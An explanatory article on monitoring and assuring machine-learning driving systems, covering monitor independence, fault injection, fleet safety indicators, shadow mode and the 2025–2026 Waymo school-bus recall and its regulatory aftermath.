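The runway experiment shows how badly a monitor can perform when the same cause affects both it and the network. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, the network got 82% of them wrong. The monitor of internal signals rejected only 6% of those errors, compared with 20% of the errors on the original images. It also rejected 46% of the noisy images that the network got right, so it did worse than chance. This is probably because the monitor examines the signals behind each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when noise prevents the network from detecting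 any.

Because the monitor of image properties doesn't depend on the network, it avoided the missed detections and rejected all of the noisiest images. But it also rejected nearly all of the images with the lightest noise, although the network was still correct on about 68% of them, so independence didn't make the monitor better at telling which images the network could handle.

Brat and Pai require that conditions that disable the monitored system not disable the monitor or the backup. This is the right requirement, but it is hard to prove for cameras and neural networks. Brat and Pai ask for independence from the monitored system itself only "to the extent possible".

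### How many trials a claim needs

If a monitor misses 1% of failures, it has a 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95% chance of detecting 299 in a row. So 299 detections without a miss support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below 1%. If the monitor misses one failure, the same claim requires 473 trials. Claiming a miss rate below 0.1% requires nearly 3,000 trials without a miss.

Testing the monitor this way is far more practical than the billions of hours needed to show that a whole vehicle almost never fails, because testers can create failures instead of waiting for them. But the result applies only to failures like those tested. In the fog example, testers who tried 299 failures in clear weather could easily find no misses, even though the monitor would miss about 21% of failures on the road.

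The trials also have to be independent. The 2,212 runway images show only 79 runways. Dario and colleagues kept all the images of each runway together when they divided their training data, because those images were so similar.

False alarms need a separate test, since they occur when nothing is wrong. To support a claim of fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours of ordinary driving without one.

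### Fault injection

*Fault injection* means introducing a fault into a system to see how it responds. Testers might blur the camera image, freeze a sensor reading, delay a message or delete a pedestrian from the object list. They can run each scenario with and without the fault, and with and without the monitor. Fault-free runs with the monitor reveal needless interventions, and runs with the fault but no monitor show whether the fault was dangerous. Testers also need to inject faults into the monitor, the switch and the backup, since a frozen monitor looks much like a working one that has detected no problem.

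Where testers inject a fault can determine the result. If they delete a pedestrian from the object list, she is still clearly visible in the camera image, so a monitor that uses the camera should find her. In real fog, both the detector and the monitor may miss her. Injecting the fault at the object list would therefore make the monitor look more independent of the detector than it is.

Injected faults can differ from real ones in other ways. A simple haze filter covers everything equally, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. Real rain darkens the scene, wets the lens and lengthens the stopping distance together, while testers often change one thing at a time. They also choose faults they have thought of, which may be the ones the designers anticipated. The results from Dang and colleagues suggest keeping some fault types out of the tuning data and using them only for the final test.

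A monitor's score also depends on the mix of faults in the test. A monitor that detects every case of sun flare and no cases of smoke would score 50% on an equal mix of the two, but 90% on a road where nine in ten faults are sun flare. To estimate harm avoided in real use, testers have to weight each result by how often that fault occurs, which they may not know for rare faults.

Testers can partly check an injected fault against recordings of real failures. They inject what they believe caused the failure into a similar scene and see whether the detector loses the same objects for about as long. If it doesn't, the injected fault is a poor substitute for the real one, even if the image looks realistic to a person.

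### Computing load

A monitor can also harm a system by taking up processor time. Suppose a car has to finish its calculations every 100 milliseconds, and perception and planning take 80. A monitor that takes 25 milliseconds on the same processor would make the car miss its deadline, even if every verdict were correct. Crowded scenes often take the longest to process, so the delay may be worst when the car most needs to react.

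A separate processor avoids this contention but adds cost, weight and power consumption. Hobbs and colleagues note that limits on size and power, and the need to withstand vibration and radiation, may force designers to choose a simpler method over an optimal one. New protection may also have to run on the computers of older aircraft. Testers should measure the longest time the monitor takes with all the other software running, because a short average on an idle desktop computer is little evidence of how the monitor will perform on a shared processor or limited hardware.

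### Attacks that provoke the fallback

The false-alarm calculations assume that nobody is trying to cause an alarm. An attacker might make a car stop by shining a light into its camera or jamming its satellite signal. If the monitor keeps the backup engaged until a human resets it, one brief attack could strand the car. An attack on many cars could block a city's roads without bypassing any of the cars' safety limits.

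Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce this risk but increase missed detections. Ignoring alarms after the first few would be worse, since an attacker could trigger those few before creating a real danger. Comparing several kinds of sensor makes an attack harder, but if any disagreement triggers a stop, the attacker needs to fool only one sensor.

Brat and Pai say little about such attacks beyond requiring that the monitor introduce no security vulnerabilities, but they also want engineers to verify that the backup is safe when started from any viable state in which the monitor might activate it. If an attacker can choose when the car stops, the stop must be safe even in places where alarms rarely occur naturally. Security testers should try to provoke alarms in the worst places, such as a tunnel or a motorway junction, and record how long the car takes to recover.

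### How much assurance a monitor can replace

Developers hope that a monitor will spare them some of the work of verifying a neural network. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a report for NASA, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) argue that existing certification methods don't suit adaptive controllers because nobody can analyse every situation such a controller will meet. They propose pairing the controller with a conventional function that engineers can certify, "significantly reducing the development rigor" that the controller needs.

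Hobbs and colleagues argue that if the monitor and backup can keep the machine safe whatever the primary controller commands, verifying safety doesn't become harder as that controller grows more complex.

In a NASA memorandum published three years after the report by Peterson and colleagues, Brat and Pai state explicitly that developers must still assure the monitored system. They argue that developers must show that the whole system is safe, accounting for hazards that arise when its parts interact. Assuring the primary controller provides another layer of defence if the monitor and backup don't work together as planned. Brat and Pai contrast this approach with the ASTM standard, which promotes run-time assurance for functions that haven't gone through the traditional process.

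The argument by Hobbs and colleagues is sound when its conditions hold. If a car knows its distance from a wall and has reliable brakes, a proven filter can stop it in time however bad the primary controller is. But a monitor with a 1% miss rate offers no such guarantee. If the primary controller fails once in 100 hours instead of once in 10,000, unprotected failures rise a hundredfold, from one in a million hours to one in 10,000, even though the monitor's miss rate is unchanged.

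Frequent failures also make the car depend more on its backup. If the backup intervenes every 100 hours and one intervention in 1,000 causes an accident, the backup would cause an accident every 100,000 hours, even if the monitor never missed a failure.

The two sides disagree less than their headline claims suggest. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance (RTA) is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. The ASTM standard, as Brat and Pai quote it, says designers "should not use RTA as a substitute for poor complex function design". Both sides also agree that the protection itself needs rigorous assurance. Brat and Pai would match the level of assurance to the worst outcome the protection is meant to prevent.

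Hobbs and colleagues ask who checks the checker. A second monitor would need checking too, so they recommend logic simple enough to verify, mathematical proofs, and checking the parts separately. For each part, engineers state what it guarantees and what it assumes about its inputs, then show that another part guarantees what it assumes. This chain ends at an assumption about the outside world, such as that the lidar will detect any wall within 60 m, and engineers have to test that assumption.

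The amount of evidence the primary controller needs is still disputed. Engineers can reasonably ask for less when the monitor has trustworthy measurements and a proven backup, as in ground-collision avoidance. For a learned pedestrian detector, Brat and Pai have the stronger argument, because the monitor may make the same errors as the detector. Engineers can't calculate the remaining risk without knowing how often the detector fails and how many of those failures the monitor would also miss.

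## Monitoring the system after release

A fleet in use covers far more distance than a test programme, so it can reveal failures that were too rare to appear in testing. A fault that occurs once in a million miles has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 miles of testing. Waymo's robotaxis were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that mileage, the same fault would appear about twice a week.

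Engineers can rarely learn much from one car's alarm. If a car brakes for no obvious reason at a junction, the cause might be low sun, a dirty lens or a plastic bag. If 30 cars brake at that junction in a week and hardly anywhere else, a map error is more likely. Engineers therefore group alarms by place, weather and software version. They also divide the number of alarms by how often the cars were in that situation, because 40 alarms at a busy junction can be a lower rate than two at a quiet one.

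### Safety performance indicators

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, prescribes topics that a safety case must address (UL, 2023).

A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement that tests one claim in the safety case while the system is in use. It may test whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether an assumption holds, or whether data from the road match what the developers expected. When the indicator crosses its threshold, the developers have evidence that the claim is wrong, even if nobody has been harmed.

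Suppose a safety case claims that a robotaxi stays stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights in at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters. With made-up figures for the fleet, developers could get from the claim to an action like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stays stopped in at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters |
| Indicator | Illegal passes per week, in a fleet that meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week |
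| Threshold | Six or more |
| Action | Keep the cars off the road at school pick-up times, find the cause, then correct the software or the claim |

The claim allows an average of two violations a week. If they occur independently at exactly that rate, six or more will occur in about 1.7% of weeks, so a threshold of six gives a false alarm roughly once in 60 weeks. If the true rate is five times as high, the indicator has a 93% chance of crossing the threshold in the first week. If the rate is only doubled, crossing it would take nearly five weeks on average.

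Waiting for injuries would be much slower. If one violation in 1,000 injured a child, a fleet with ten violations a week would drive for about two years, on average, before the first injury.

The indicator is only as accurate as the method used to find violations. A car that fails to recognise a school bus drives past without logging a violation or even an encounter, so a very bad detector could produce a record with no violations. Developers need a second source of data, such as cameras on the buses.

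With two sources, they can also estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose the cars' logs contain 12 violations, the bus cameras recorded 20, and eight appear in both. The logs therefore contain 40% of the violations the cameras recorded. If they also contain 40% of all violations, the total is 12/0.4 = 30. The two sources together recorded 24, so about six are missing from both. This works only if the sources miss violations independently. If sun glare affects both kinds of camera at the same time, the estimate will be too low.

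Assumptions about people need indicators too. A safety case might assume that remote staff correctly answer queries from the cars, and developers could test this by having a second person check a sample of the answers.

### Graded release and shadow mode

Some capabilities are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. For these, Porter and colleagues propose a graded release modelled on the training of hospital doctors. Developers train the system in all its capabilities, but the military first certifies only the least risky one, for use under supervision. While using that capability, the system also works out and records what it would have done with the riskier ones. Testers use these records to approve riskier capabilities and reduce supervision, one step at a time.

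For example, a mine-clearing robot that leaves the disarming to a human could record which mines it would have disarmed itself. If those choices are right often enough, testers could let it disarm the simplest type of mine with a human ready to stop it, and keep recording its choices about the others. They should decide beforehand how often the robot must be right, because if the programme falls behind schedule they will be tempted to accept whatever accuracy it has reached.

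A decision function in *shadow mode* runs on live data and records its choices without carrying them out. This is a safe way to test it on real inputs. Shadow mode suits perception well, because relabelling an object doesn't by itself change what the camera sees next. It also works well for counting a monitor's false alarms. If a monitor would have stopped the car 40 times in a month, and the car drove on each time without coming close to anything, those stops would probably have been needless.

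Shadow mode is much weaker for testing actions, because the system's choices are not carried out and so nothing reacts to them. For example, a shadow planner may choose to merge into a small gap. In the recording, the driver behind continues at the same speed because no car pulled in front, so testers don't learn whether that driver would have braked in time.

Errors don't accumulate in shadow mode either. Suppose a shadow controller always aims half a degree to the right of the lane. If it were driving at 20 m/s, the car would drift sideways by about 0.17 m every second and, with 0.9 m to spare, leave its lane in about five seconds. But the live controller keeps the car in the middle, so the log contains only a steady disagreement of half a degree, which looks harmless. The shadow controller might have corrected itself after drifting a little, but there is no way to tell from the log because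 the car never drifted.

A cautious live controller makes the problem worse because it avoids the situations that would test the riskier capability hardest. Testers can start a simulation at the moment the live and shadow choices differ, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts other people's reactions. A good shadow record therefore justifies only a limited live trial, although a bad one is a good reason to refuse permission for live use.

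### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it and down its far side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after finding a media report of the incident. The agency considered it likely that similar incidents had happened before, given the fleet's mileage.

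Waymo gives its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed a different part of the software, which predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the feature could treat a car that was yielding to a school bus as an obstruction and make it drive on to clear the path.

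| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First event that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
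| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car with the fix passes a school bus in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

#### Who found the pattern

Waymo and outsiders both found the problem. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October its engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. This is roughly how a safety performance indicator should work, although Waymo doesn't say whether the analysis began before NHTSA's investigation.

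After the Atlanta case, the Austin school district's police reviewed video from the buses' stop-arm cameras. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, their assistant chief said that bus drivers had not reported any of the violations. The Los Angeles district had no documented incidents, according to Education Week (2026), but that is weak evidence of good driving unless somebody looked for incidents.

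Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone counted 19 violations, over a period that started in August, before the release was widespread. The counts may differ because not every violation leads to a citation, but some of the violations may also have had another cause.

#### Whether the fix worked

Austin ISD complained in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school travel hours. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. Four days after the letter, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it planned to file a recall.

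Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so those five violations don't prove that it failed. The company believed its updated cars were better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

But violations continued. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more in eight weeks, compared with about 1.5 a week before. Schools were closed for part of that time, though. If the holidays left five weeks of classes, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average, and five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. The Austin counts are too small to show whether the fix reduced violations.

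At least one of the later violations happened in a new way, after a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on this incident, which happened on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash. Waymo's fix made the car prioritize staying stopped for an active school bus over clearing the way, but that doesn't help if a person tells the car that the signals are off. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

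The inquiry that NHTSA announced in November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Austin's early figures do not show this pattern, because 19 of the first 24 violations there had happened by 20 November. NHTSA must therefore be counting later incidents or incidents elsewhere. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). This is encouraging, but violations that nobody notices do not lead to citations.

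#### What monitors could have found

A monitor that checked only for collisions would have found nothing in the autumn, because there were none. A simple rule that the car must not move off while tracking a school bus with active signals might have caught the original fault. The cars were already yielding to the buses, so the object list probably contained the data for this check.

The same rule might not have helped on 12 January, when the car could not determine whether the signals were on. A stricter rule would keep the car stopped until its own sensors detected that the signals were off, whatever the remote agent said. That would have prevented this violation, but a car might then block the road beside a parked bus until somebody came to move it.

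The rise in violations could only be measured across the fleet, but a count of violations leaves out much of what an investigator needs. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which would turn the count into a rate. It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, and requested video synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions of other road users' movements. In the autumn incidents, those predictions would help show whether the software had concluded that the car was blocking the bus.

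### Checking the limits again after an update

An update can invalidate a monitor, just as Waymo's new predictions disrupted its yielding feature. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an image's score exceeds 14, and ordinary images have an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary images cause a false alarm. If developers retrain the network and the average rises to 12 with the same standard deviation, that rate rises to about 16%. If the average instead falls to 8, the rate drops to about 0.1%, but the monitor probably misses more of the images it should catch. Either shift can occur even if retraining makes the network more accurate.

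Deploying the cars in a new city can invalidate the same settings, even if the software hasn't changed, because the calibration data no longer resemble what the cars encounter.

| What to check | After retraining | In a new city |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for unfamiliar images | Recalculate the scores of ordinary images with the new network | Record ordinary images there, because buildings, light and plants differ |
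| Conformal calibration | Run the new network on the stored calibration runs | Record new runs |
| Allowance for error in measured distances | Measure the errors again | Measure them in local weather and traffic |
| Backup controller | Check that the monitor still triggers it in time | Check hills, road grip and safe places to stop |
| Rules about behaviour | Test every later stage with the new outputs | Check local traffic law and road markings |
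| Fleet indicators | Separate the counts by software version | Recalculate how many events to expect |

Retraining creates less work if developers kept the raw sensor data, because they can run the new network on old recordings. If they kept only the old detector's object lists, they have to drive the calibration runs again.

Moving a system to a new city can increase unprotected failures more than total failures. The controller in the earlier example fails once in 10,000 hours, and a fifth of its failures are caused by fog that also blinds the monitor. In a city with twice as much fog, total failures rise by only a fifth, but unprotected failures nearly double, from 2.1 to 4.1 per 100,000 hours.

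Operating conditions also change even when nobody modifies the system. Lenses get scratched, trees lose their leaves, and a school district may buy buses of a new design. Engineers can look for such drift by checking how often the monitor raises an alarm. If it is expected to raise a false alarm in 5% of ordinary runs, 1,000 independent runs should produce about 50, and 80 would be hard to explain by chance. But the alarm rate may stay the same while the detector gets worse, for example if it starts to miss buses of the new design without giving them unusual scores. Engineers should therefore also label a random sample of recent recordings and measure the detector's errors directly.

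Developers often install an update in a few cars first so that they can compare the old and new versions on the same roads. This is sensible, but rare faults take longer to show up in a small group. In the school-bus example, a tenth of the fleet would meet only 200 stopped buses a week. Even if the update raised the violation rate fivefold, to five per 1,000 encounters, those cars would commit only about one violation a week.

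When a limit proves wrong, narrowing the operational domain is often quicker than correcting the software. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let its cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps on all the affected cars by 20 April, while it worked on a permanent fix. NHTSA also reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones and continue at speed. Keeping the cars off Austin's roads at school travel times would have been a similar measure.

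### Duties to monitor and report

US reporting rules focus on crashes. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report certain crashes within five calendar days of learning of them, and other crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems monthly. The third amended version took effect on 16 June 2025, and the agency has since sought to extend the data collection for three years. None of the school-bus violations in Waymo's recall report involved a collision, so the order would not have required Waymo to report them. Waymo filed the recall report under a separate duty to report safety defects, but only after it had decided to hold a recall.

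The crash data also have weaknesses. NHTSA acknowledges that some companies confused automated driving with driver assistance in earlier reports. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the new version for dropping some requirements and doing little about underreporting.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems is broader but was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the agreement on 30 July. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected it to take about a month. The UN forum also adopted identical rules under a second agreement, which is the only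 one of the two that the US belongs to. The US would have to put those rules into national law before they could bind Waymo.

The UN rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system throughout the life of the driving system, and to monitor its performance continuously. Manufacturers must also report "critical and significant occurrences" under the draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An illegal pass without a crash could count as critical or significant, depending on how regulators interpret those terms. GlobalAutoRegs lists guidance on report templates and safety performance indicators as settled, while work continues on examples of reportable occurrences and metrics for driving outside the operational domain.

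The European Union has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Besides performance tests, the rules require manufacturers to have a safety management system and to provide documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. In non-binding guidance on machine learning from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to collect data in service and check that their safety assumptions still hold.

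The Department of Defense guidebook isn't binding either. It covers testing after a military system has been accepted, during operation and maintenance, and recommends repeated tests to gather evidence on whether the system remains trustworthy. Military programmes may need to do more of this checking themselves, since they can't count on outsiders, such as a school district with cameras, to find their mistakes.
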